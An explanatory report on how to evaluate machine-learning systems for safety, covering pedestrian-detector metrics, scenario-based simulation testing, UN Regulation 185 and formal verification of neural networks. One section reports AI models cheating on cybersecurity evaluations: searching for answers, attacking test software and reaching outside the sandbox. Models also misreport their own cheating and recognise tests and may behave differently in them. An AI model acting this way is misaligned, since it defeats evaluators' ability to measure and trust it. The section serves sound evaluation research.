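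Two common measures for pedestrian detectors are recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are real pedestrians. Neither depends on whether a missed person was standing in front of the car or on a distant pavement. A safety-weighted score multiplies the rate of each type of error by the probability that it leads to harm and by the severity of that harm. The weights are estimates, but leaving them out treats all errors as equally dangerous.

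How long a miss lasts also matters. Consider two detectors tested on 100 pedestrians, each in view for 50 frames. Both detectors miss the pedestrian in 250 of the 5,000 frames, or 5%. The first misses each pedestrian in two or three scattered frames. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 2 metres between frames, so an isolated miss delays braking by about that distance. The second finds 95 of the pedestrians in all 50 of their frames but never finds the other five. A better score would count how often a detector fails to confirm a pedestrian while there is still time to brake. The emergency brake's requirement for five-image sequences comes closer to this.

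### Estimating performance by situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method that keeps a separate performance estimate for each situation. Engineers choose features of the domain, such as weather and time of day, and treat every combination as one situation. For each, they count successes *r* and failures *s*. With no prior reason to expect either, the method gives

> estimated success rate = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)
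>
> uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Before there is any data, the estimate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. If engineers are only 80% sure that a failure occurred in fog, they add 0.8 of a failure to the fog count and 0.2 to the alternative. They then weight each situation's estimate by how often that situation occurs to get an overall figure.

Herd and colleagues applied this to an object detector trained on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images, and tested it on images outside the training set. These are some of its results for people:

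| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled recall looks precise because it is calculated from 24,650 people, but only 22 of them appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. Estimating recall separately for each situation, then weighting the estimates by how often each situation occurs, gives the same overall recall with about 21 times the uncertainty. The extra uncertainty comes from having little data for some situations and from not knowing exactly how often each occurs.

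If the 22 cases are independent, they are enough to put recall in this fog between about 10% and 44% with 95% probability, well below the average. But several of the people may have been in the same image, which would make the evidence weaker. Herd and colleagues recommend either collecting more data for such conditions or not using the system in them.

The method depends on correct information about the conditions. When the researchers deliberately labeled some clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog rose. The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features with three values each produce 59,049 combinations, more than twice the number of people in this test. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that they count all misses equally, whether the person was close and fully visible or far away and mostly hidden. The method also gives no estimate for situations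 that nobody has defined.

### When models leave their benchmarks

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed models that used chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 studies, of which 62 passed their quality screening, and judged none of the models in those 62 fit for clinical use. Some developers had taken their examples of non-COVID pneumonia from X-rays of children aged one to five, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. Others used public datasets assembled from older ones, so the same image could appear in both training and test data.

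External validation, in which testers run the finished model on data from places not involved in its development, would expose many such faults. The MLEAP Consortium saw the need for this with a model that transcribes air traffic control instructions. The target was to get at most 10% of words wrong, whatever the speaker's accent. Airbus had trained its model only on recordings from French airports, and it did less well on a wider range of accents. Other models, trained on more varied speech, also missed the target. The consortium's aircraft damage detectors did poorly on test images, partly because there was too little training data for such large networks, although a newer design came close to the 95% accuracy target.

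Testers can also create a shift deliberately by altering the images in a reference set and measuring how far performance drops. If they rotate an overhead satellite image, for example, they rotate the labels with it, and the detector should still find the same objects. This provides evidence of robustness only to the changes they chose. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues note in *MLEAP Final Report* that engineers can currently verify most robustness properties only locally, meaning close to particular inputs. They recommend combining statistical tests with mathematical methods and trials in realistic conditions.

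### Calculating a limit from the training data

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a model can perform on new data than on its training data. If one were tight enough, developers could rely less on test sets. A simple version applies when examples are independent and come from the same distribution as real use. With probability at least 1 − *α*,

> true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln *k* + ln(1/*α*)) / 2*n*)

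Here *n* is the number of training examples and *k* is the number of models that training could have produced. The bound has to allow for all *k* models because the final one is selected for doing well on those examples.

The same formula works for a test set, with the test error in place of the training error. Because the developers fixed the model before the test, *k* is 1, and 3,000 images give a margin of 2.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. A network with 7 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^224,000,000 possible settings, so developers would need about 31 billion independent examples to get a margin of 5 percentage points from the training data alone.

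The MLEAP Consortium tried more refined bounds, some of which use information from the training process. A bound of 1 or more in the table is uninformative, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

| Use | Approximate number of parameters | Range of four bounds after training |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting dents in aircraft | 7 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Transcribing air traffic control | 310 million | 7 to 16,425 |
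| Drone collision avoidance | 13,000 | 0.008 to 0.1 |

Even for collision avoidance, several other bounds exceeded 1 when the consortium retrained one of the networks. The tight results also come from the case where engineers need them least, because they already have the complete tables that the network is supposed to reproduce and can check its answers against the entries directly. A low average error is not enough here either, because the calculated costs of two instructions may differ by only 1%, so a small error can make the network choose the wrong one.

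*Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) likewise describes current bounds as too loose to predict much about how neural networks behave. The consortium also looked briefly at conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. That probability is an average over all inputs, so it could be much lower in fog.

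### What changes with general-purpose models

A large general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, can produce text, computer code and commands for other software. Testers can't list every acceptable answer beforehand, so people or another model have to judge the answers. Mistakes in judging are a form of label error. Results can also depend on how testers phrase a request. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by the UK AI Security Institute on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in which scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the prompt was phrased as a question.

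Keeping test data separate is harder for large language models, because developers train them on huge amounts of public text that may include benchmark questions and their answers, a problem known as contamination. If a model has memorised the answers to 20% of the questions and can solve 60% of the rest, it scores 68%. Unpublished questions avoid this problem. If the questions are published, a model with internet access may also find solutions during the test.

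AISI found this and other kinds of cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to get the answer in ways the rules didn't allow. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked the software running the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models and that the rate of such attempts was 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, but did no damage.

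AISI detected these attempts with another language model that reviewed each run, so the rates are lower limits. Asking the models was unreliable, since they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI staff read the records of published capability tests and, to their knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. Reading the records takes time, which testers may not have just before a release.

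A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. If so, 3,000 test cases without a failure limit the failure rate only under test conditions. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and leading commercial models also did well above chance. On one benchmark of professional work, GPT-5.4 more often based its judgement on the underlying task, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated explicit signs of a test as decisive.

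A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in one. Testers often look for cases where a model says, without being asked, that it might be in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, in which about 9% of the records from one alignment test contained such remarks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found them extremely rare in its own tests, but warns that the search can miss some and that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

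Improvements in test results are harder to interpret when models can recognise that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* describes work in which OpenAI trained models not to act covertly against their instructions. The training reduced covert behaviour in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests, and that part would not carry over to real use.

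## Simulation and scenario tests

Test sets measure only the detector's performance, and they contain few of the most dangerous situations because it would be unsafe to send people in front of moving cars to photograph them. In a simulator, engineers can stage these situations thousands of times and test how the whole system reacts. Choosing situations deliberately, instead of waiting for them to occur on the road, is called scenario-based testing. Engineers can also stage scenarios on a test track, but a simulator gives them more control and cannot injure anyone.

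### From a description to a single run

Engineers commonly describe scenarios at four levels of detail, as Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, explain. For the emergency brake, with invented values, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Plain language | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van |
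| Abstract | The same description in a form that software can read | Two-lane country road; parked van on the right; pedestrian hidden by van, crossing to the left |
| Logical | A range for each parameter | Car at 50–90 km/h; pedestrian at 1–3 m/s; pedestrian appears 10–80 m ahead |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | 70 km/h; 1.5 m/s; 40 m |

Only a concrete scenario is complete enough to run. Engineers can try only some of the possible values, and their choice is partly arbitrary. If they vary the height of the sun in steps of five degrees, they can miss a detector failure that occurs only within a two-degree band.

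Each run also needs a pass/fail rule. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, warn that a badly chosen scenario can make the verdict meaningless. At 70 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 24 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If a pedestrian appears 20 metres ahead, the car cannot avoid a collision. Braking at that rate would still cut the impact speed to about 27 km/h, but a rule based only on whether a collision occurred would not count that reduction. Li and colleagues find that most methods for generating critical tests do not account for the vehicle's physical limits, and so reject systems without justification.

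A test can also be too easy. For example, a car that approaches a green light and can drive through without changing speed will pass whether or not it detected the light.

### Putting the system in the loop

When engineers replay recorded drives through new software, the images are real but don't change in response to the software's actions. If the new version brakes half a second earlier than the recorded car did, the next images still show the view from a car that hasn't slowed down. Replay can therefore show when the detector would first report a pedestrian, but not whether the car would have stopped.

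A simulator with rendered sensors tests the car's software in a closed loop. It uses a three-dimensional model of the road to calculate what the camera and radar would receive at the car's current position. The software processes these signals and issues commands, the simulator moves the car in response, and the cycle repeats. London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, divides the physics into the environment (weather and light), the scene (objects and how their materials reflect light) and the sensor itself.

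How accurate each part of a simulation must be depends on the test. The University of York's *Using simulation* advises that tests of sensing need a close match to the raw data from real sensors, but not a detailed model of how the vehicle moves. A test of stopping distance needs good models of the tyres and brakes. Engineers can also skip the images and give the planning software a list of objects. This runs much faster but can't show whether the detector would miss a pedestrian, because the detector isn't running. Later, they can feed simulated signals to the real on-board hardware.

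A newer option is a learned world model, a neural network trained on driving recordings to predict the next images from the previous ones and the car's actions. Its images can look like real recordings and still change when the simulated car brakes. But the network has learned how the world behaves from examples, so it might make errors such as showing a pedestrian who walks behind a van and never reappears. It is also likely to be least accurate in situations that are rare in its training data, which are often the ones engineers most want to simulate.

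### Why covering every scenario does not give a failure rate

Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the probability of failure per random scenario. This is the probability that the system fails in a concrete scenario drawn at random according to the operational profile. A failure can be a crash, a near miss or any other event the assessor chooses. If engineers divide the operational design domain into *n* categories, the probability is

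> *θ* = *p*₁*θ*₁ + *p*₂*θ*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*θ*ₙ

where *pᵢ* is the share of real encounters that belong to category *i*, and *θᵢ* is the probability of failure in that category.

Coverage of the operational design domain is the share of its categories, or of combinations of its conditions, that the tests include. It doesn't account for how often each one occurs in real use. Suppose engineers define ten categories and simulate a car 100 times in each, so coverage is 100%. The car fails five times, always in the same category, so its estimated failure probability there is 5%. If that category makes up 40% of real encounters, it adds 2% to the overall failure probability. If it makes up one encounter in 100,000, it adds 5 in 10 million. The risk differs by a factor of 40,000, although coverage and test results are the same.

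Coverage can also mislead within a category. Testers who see a car handle a difficult manoeuvre tend to assume that it would handle an easier version. Li and colleagues call an autopilot rational if this assumption holds. They call it determinate if, whenever it passes a manoeuvre from one starting point, it would also pass from every point along the way. They tested eight open autopilots and found that most did not have these properties, so testers cannot try only the hardest cases on such systems and infer the rest.

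Engineers often stop testing when they reach a coverage target. Zhao and colleagues argue that the decision to stop should depend on how much residual risk people will accept, which requires an estimate of *θ*. To estimate it, engineers need to know how often each kind of scenario occurs, which changes as authorities build new roads or set up roadworks.

### Estimating the risk from a rare scenario

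With importance sampling, testers can simulate a rare scenario far more often than it occurs in real use, then weight each run to correct for the excess. The weight is the scenario's frequency in real use divided by its frequency in the test.

Suppose an automated car experiences a close cut-in, in which another car moves into its lane just ahead, in 1 of 100,000 encounters with other traffic. Testers simulate 2,000 encounters and make half of them close cut-ins. The car fails in 20 of these 1,000 runs and in none of the others. Each cut-in has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimate is

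> 20 × 0.00002 / 2,000 = 0.0000002

or 2 failures per 10 million encounters. If the car has one encounter every 2 km, this is one failure per 10 million km. Without the weights, the failure rate would be 20 in 2,000, or 1%, which is 50,000 times too high. Random sampling would need about 100 million simulated encounters to produce 20 failures.

An error in the assumed frequency causes a proportional error in the result. If close cut-ins actually occur in 1 of 20,000 encounters, the true failure rate is five times higher, or one failure per 2 million km. More simulated runs wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the frequency comes from outside the simulator. Suppose engineers estimated it from recordings of 400,000 encounters that included four close cut-ins. With 95% confidence, the true frequency is then between about 0.27 and 2.6 per 100,000, so the failure probability is between 0.5 and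 5 per 10 million. This range doesn't include the uncertainty from having seen only 20 failures.

The weights also have to be right within the category. Suppose half of the simulated cut-ins left a gap of less than 10 metres, and 19 of the 20 failures happened in those 500 runs. If only 10% of real close cut-ins leave a gap that small, the failure probability per cut-in falls from 2% to about 0.56%, which also lowers the overall estimate. When an optimisation program chooses the runs, testers may not know how likely it was to pick each one, in which case they can only approximate the weights.

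The car failed in none of the 1,000 ordinary encounters, so they add nothing to the estimate, but they are only weak evidence that ordinary encounters are safe. By the zero-failure rule, the car could still fail in up to 0.3% of ordinary encounters, which is 15,000 times the estimated risk from cut-ins. The estimate of 2 per 10 million therefore covers only the risk from close cut-ins.

### Whether scenarios or kilometres find more of the risk

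Engineers also test to find faults and fix them. Zhao and colleagues show that neither scenario testing nor ordinary driving is always better for this, even though scenario testing concentrates on difficult situations.

They treat mileage testing as a random draw of scenarios from the operational profile. In their simplest model, the system has one fault, which causes a failure with probability *q* per random scenario. If testing triggers the fault, engineers remove it completely and add no new one. After *t* random scenarios, the expected failure probability is

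> *q*(1 − *q*)^*t*

Scenario testing divides the same *t* runs equally among *n* categories. If the fault lies in a single category and causes a failure with probability *d* in each run there, the expected failure probability is

> *q*(1 − *d*)^(*t*/*n*)

The table applies these formulas to 10,000 runs and 100 categories, with invented faults.

| | Fault in a rare category | Fault in a common category |
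|---|---|---|
| Category's share of real encounters | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Failures within the category | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failure probability before testing | 10 per million | 500 per million |
| Chance that mileage testing finds the fault | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Chance that scenario testing finds it | 99.997% | 9.5% |
| Expected failure probability after mileage testing | 9 per million | 3.4 per million |
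| Expected failure probability after scenario testing | 0.0003 per million | 452 per million |

Scenario testing does better in the first case because it runs 100 tests on a category that random driving would probably reach only once. It does worse in the second because 99% of its runs are in categories without the fault. It does better than random driving only when the category with the fault makes up less than 1/*n* of real encounters. When a fault is spread evenly over all categories, scenario testing does better only if testers can pick runs that are more likely to fail than random ones.

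The number of faults found is a poor measure of progress. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a thousand of these prevents as many failures as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years. The model assumes perfect repairs, which retraining doesn't guarantee.

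Engineers can use scenario tests for rare and dangerous situations they have thought of, and ordinary driving to look for common faults in situations they assumed were easy.

### How far simulated failures match real ones

Under the zero-failure rule, showing that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10 million scenarios takes 30 million random runs without a failure. If each run lasts 20 seconds, 1,000 simulators running at normal speed would finish in about a week, so the number of runs is a much smaller obstacle than it is on the road. But the result describes a simulated car among simulated pedestrians, and it applies to real roads only as far as the simulation matches them. The emergency brake in the running example was built in a simulator, so its results don't show how close that match is.

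Researchers can measure how well simulated images match real ones by comparing individual images, comparing whole collections statistically, or checking whether the detector gives the same output on both. Comparing outputs is more relevant to safety, because an image can look convincing to a person and still mislead a network. London reports that his company, the simulator maker rFpro, has validated its fog against theoretical data and its camera model against theoretical and experimental data. Agreement with theory suggests that the programmers got the physics right, but it doesn't show that a detector misses the same pedestrians in real fog as in simulated fog.

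Engineers can check the simulator more directly by running the same concrete scenarios in it and on a track. Suppose they run 200 scenarios and the car fails ten in each setting, so both failure rates are 5%. If only four scenarios fail in both settings, the simulator has missed six real failures, which can put a dangerous car on the road, and produced six false ones, which waste engineers' time. Engineers therefore have to compare the results scenario by scenario.

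Zhao and colleagues propose a test of whether a simulator gives the right failure probability. Testers estimate this probability separately from road runs and simulated runs. The simulator passes if they are confident enough that the two estimates differ by less than a chosen tolerance. In an example with made-up data, Zhao and colleagues count near misses as failures and require 95% confidence that the difference is below 2 percentage points.

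| Step | Near misses on the road | Near misses in simulation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 17 of 500 (3.4%) | 45 of 2,000 (2.25%) | 83% |
| More simulated runs | The same 17 of 500 | 102 of 4,000 (2.55%) | 91% |
| Improved simulator | The same 17 of 500 | 58 of 2,000 (2.9%) | Just over 95% |

More runs reduce the random error in an estimate but can't remove a simulator's bias, so the testers in the example eventually have to improve the simulator. They then simulate 50,000 scenarios and obtain a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%. This narrow interval covers only the simulator's rate and doesn't include the 3.4% measured on the road. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the real rate could be close to 5%.

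The example also compares the improved simulator with the same 500 road runs that exposed its weakness. The simulator may now match those runs better than it would match new ones, just as a model can overfit a test set that its developers use repeatedly. New road runs would be a fairer check.

The test is much easier to pass when failures are rare. Five hundred road runs will usually contain no crashes, and a simulator that also produces none matches them perfectly, even if it can't reproduce the conditions that cause crashes. Zhao and colleagues accept that failing their test is more informative than passing it. Before trusting a simulator, they would also want evidence about its physical models and how it was developed, and they recommend repeating the comparison as data arrive from cars in use. They leave the mathematics for combining this evidence to future work.

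### What the UN rules require of a simulator

A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, draft Regulation 185, is not yet in force. Parties to the underlying agreement have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026).

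Manufacturers who use simulation as evidence have to show that it is credible. London describes what the draft required before the vote:

- **Scope and limitations.** Manufacturers describe each toolchain, the set of programs and models that produces the results, and state what it can and cannot simulate. A June amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) proposed a separate paragraph for this duty.
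- **Assumptions and uncertainty.** They list what the models take for granted and where the results could be wrong.
- **Numerical error.** They estimate the error that comes from the calculation itself. If a simulator updates positions 20 times a second, for example, a car at 70 km/h moves almost a metre between updates.
- **Validation against physical tests.** They compare simulated with real results and explain any discrepancies.
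- **Traceability.** They document the path from each simulation to the safety claim it supports. In practice, this means recording which version and settings of the simulator produced each result.

The draft set no minimum accuracy. A simulator's quality has to be in proportion to the risk, so a manufacturer could use a crude simulator for an early search but would need a better one for a decision about braking. London suggests that the drafters avoided a threshold because toolchains are hard to compare. The assessor therefore has to judge whether an explained discrepancy is acceptable.

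Under guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors can ask for changes to starting conditions or parameter ranges, as long as the toolchain can handle them. This lets them check that the manufacturer's chosen runs are representative, and helps guard against a simulator that engineers have tuned to a fixed list of scenarios.

The rules also require evidence of coverage. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph that requires manufacturers to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" they used to decide that coverage was reasonable. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, concludes that miles driven are not evidence. This conclusion is too strong, because another paragraph it quotes calls for assessors to consider virtual, track and real-world results together.

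A European Commission proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would judge coverage by four things: the operating environment, the driving skills tested, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules. According to a footnote, none is enough alone. All four together would still not give a failure probability, for the reasons Zhao and colleagues set out. Another Commission proposal, on scenario selection, would have manufacturers justify the number of scenarios they chose but removes references to statistical methods for assessing sample size. A manufacturer could therefore meet its coverage target without estimating how often the car would fail.

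## Mathematical proof about trained networks

A test shows what a network does on the inputs that testers tried. Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs at once. A program called a verifier reads the network's parameters and tries to prove a statement of this form:

> For every input in set *X*, the output lies in set *Y*.

A successful proof covers every input in *X*, including rare ones, so the result needs no failure rate or operational profile. If the statement is false, the verifier may find a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output falls outside *Y*. It can also run out of time. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier sound if everything it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true statement true. Unsoundness is the more serious flaw because a false proof can lead people to deploy a dangerous system,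 while incompleteness wastes time.

Engineers choose a set of inputs *X* and a set of outputs *Y*. For a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions, *X* could be every situation with another aircraft close on the left, and *Y* every output except "turn left". Requiring every input in *X* to produce an output in *Y* specifies a property of the function the network is supposed to compute. The inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers can write down exactly which situations they mean.

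For images, engineers usually settle for proving local robustness. They take one photograph that the network classifies correctly and allow every colour value in it to change by up to, say, 2 steps out of 255. A verifier then tries to prove that no such change alters the classification. A proof covers only that photograph and those slightly altered versions of it.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

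Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a tiny network with two inputs:

> *y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

Suppose *x*₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, *x*₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and engineers want to prove that *y* is at least 0.3. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a range through each step of the calculation:

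1. *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and *x*₁ − *x*₂ between 0 and 0.4.
2. Neither range contains negative numbers, so the ReLUs change nothing.
3. *y* is therefore at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and at most 1.0 − 0 = 1.0.

These bounds are correct but too wide. Since the ReLUs change nothing, *y* equals 2*x*₂, which lies between 0.4 and 0.8. For *y* to reach 0.2, *x*₁ would have to be 0.4 in the first term and 0.6 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it treats the two occurrences of *x*₁ as independent, so it fails to prove the property even though the property is true.

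Branch-and-bound divides the problem into smaller ones. If the verifier halves both input ranges, it gets four boxes:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Bounds on *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.9 |

In every box *y* is at least 0.3, which proves the property. To prove that *y* is at least 0.35, the verifier would only need to split the top two boxes again. It could never prove this way that *y* is at least 0.4, even though that is true, because each split brings the lower bound closer to 0.4 without reaching it.

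Halving the range of each of two inputs gives four boxes, and doing the same for five inputs gives 32. An image with 150,528 colour values would give 2^150,528 boxes, so verifiers for image networks usually split on neurons instead. If a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, they treat the two cases separately, and the ReLU is linear in each. The number of combinations of cases can still double with every such neuron.

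Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. A verifier can get them by tracking formulas instead of ranges. In the example, it would subtract *x*₁ − *x*₂ from *x*₁ + *x*₂, get 2*x*₂, and find the exact range immediately. When a ReLU's input *z* could have either sign, the verifier bounds the ReLU between two straight lines. For example, if *z* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2 and at least *αz*, for any *α* from 0 to 1. The verifier then adjusts *α* to make the final bounds as tight as possible.

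### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known early use of these methods was on ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system that the MLEAP Consortium also examined. In 2017, Katz and colleagues published ten properties for its 45 networks. Each network has five inputs, 300 neurons and five outputs, one for each possible instruction. The system follows the instruction with the lowest output, so a property can require that a particular instruction never has the lowest output in certain situations.

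Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six others apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished. At the 2026 competition, three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

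Of the 186 properties, 139 were proved and the other 47 had counterexamples. In a newer set of 50 problems about monotonicity (whether an output moves in only one direction as an input increases), every property was false. Each counterexample is a specific encounter that engineers can examine, but they still have to find out whether it could occur in flight, and whether the aircraft would get too close or the network would correct its advice a moment later.

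### What verifiers can solve in 2026

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164, or 94%, by finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The third-placed verifier solved 79%, and a deliberately simple one that doesn't split anything solved 46%. The table shows the winner's results on some of the networks.

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
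|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadcopter | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predictor of aircraft part life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

This is a great improvement on 2023, when *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) described formal verifiers as slow and limited to small networks of simple design. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change. For the much smaller traffic sign classifiers, all pixels could change by between 1 and 15 steps, and no verifier proved any property. The 94% also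 depends on which problems people submitted. Some submitters removed the easy ones, and all had to keep within a time limit.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Eight of the 13 verifiers produced at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool, produced 955 of these answers, largely because a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. The other seven produced 180 in total, including 94 from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth. The winner produced one, on a problem set that its own developers had proposed and that contained hidden counterexamples.

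There may be more errors, because the organisers usually don't know the right answers. They reject a claimed proof only if another verifier produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed. On 200 problems about small vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all of them, while the overall winner did so for 123. ACT may be much better at these problems, or wrong about some of them. The competition can't show which, because the problem setters had removed problems with counterexamples that a standard search could find.

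A verifier's answers are easier to trust if it also produces a certificate that a much simpler program can check. To rule out values of *y* below 0.3 in the example above, the certificate could be an instruction to double the inequality *x*₂ ≥ 0.2, which gives *y* ≥ 0.4. Checking this takes one multiplication, however long the verifier took to find it. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker and proved it correct. Ladner and colleagues would like to require certificates from all competitors eventually.

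Engineers can currently prove less when their proofs must be independently checked. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) checked bounds in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step follows from its rules. It proved 6 of 30 problems about handwritten digits in Lean, while a tool without this check reported proving 13. Even those 6 proofs depend partly on trust, because the check used the computer's ordinary arithmetic, which Lean can't verify.

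Researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to write a competitive verifier, Vibecheck, in two months. It came second, solving 3,108 problems, and none of its answers were found wrong.

### Statistical certificates

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for networks of any size, because it only requires running them. Engineers replace the network with a vote. They make many copies of an image, add different random noise to each, and use the answer that the network gives most often. If the original image changes slightly, most of its noisy copies still look like copies that could have come from the unchanged image, so the vote can shift only a little. With normally distributed noise, the vote cannot change as long as the alteration is smaller than

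> *R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, *p* is a lower bound (above 50%) on the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values.

Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, *σ* is 0.25, and the network classifies all 3,000 noisy copies as "pedestrian". By the zero-failure rule, *p* is at least 99.9% with 95% confidence, so *R* is 0.25 × 3.09, or about 0.77. In an image with 150,528 colour values, an attacker could change one value by 77% of its range, or every value by half a step on a 0-to-255 scale, without changing the vote. Using ten times as many copies would raise *R* only to 0.93. Adding more noise would raise *R* faster, but would also make pedestrians harder to recognise.

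Unlike a proof about the network, the certificate for each image has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, although using more copies can reduce that chance. The certificate also applies to the vote, not the original network, so the car has to run the vote while driving. With 100 copies of each image and ten images a second, the network has to run 1,000 times a second.

Testing a network directly on random alterations of an input gives a weaker kind of certificate. If 3,000 alterations cause no error, the share of harmful ones is probably no more than about 0.1%. This may be enough for sensor noise, but an attacker can search for the harmful ones. Verifiers that rely on searching can also miss violations. SobolBox, which declares a property true if its search finds no sign of a violation, gave wrong answers on two of 21 problems about image generators.

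Durand and colleagues propose using carefully chosen simulated cases to estimate the probability of failure over the whole operational design domain. This estimate addresses the hazard more directly than local robustness does, but it has the same limits as the scenario tests described earlier.

### No formula for a pedestrian

The emergency brake's engineers would like to prove that the detector finds every pedestrian within 50 metres. To state this formally, they would need to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and they used machine learning because they had no such definition. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements concern objects and their positions, whereas a perception network receives pixels.

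The closest problems in the competition use a simplified version of the object detector YOLO. The verifier must prove that at least one of the network's boxes still reports the same object when the image changes slightly, and the winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases. The property doesn't rule out additional, false detections, so for the emergency brake it would address missed pedestrians but not ghost braking.

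Verifiers can also handle only changes much smaller than those a car encounters on the road. One group of problems involves camera movements as small as 0.01 millimetres, while a car at 70 km/h moves about 2 metres between images. Durand and colleagues note that most methods allow for noise in individual pixels, which can represent sensor errors but not changes in brightness or scale.

Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but they lose accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort images into ten classes:

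| Permitted change per colour value | Correct on unchanged images | Proved correct for all permitted changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps of 255 | 84% | 66% |
| 8 steps of 255 | 57% | 35% |

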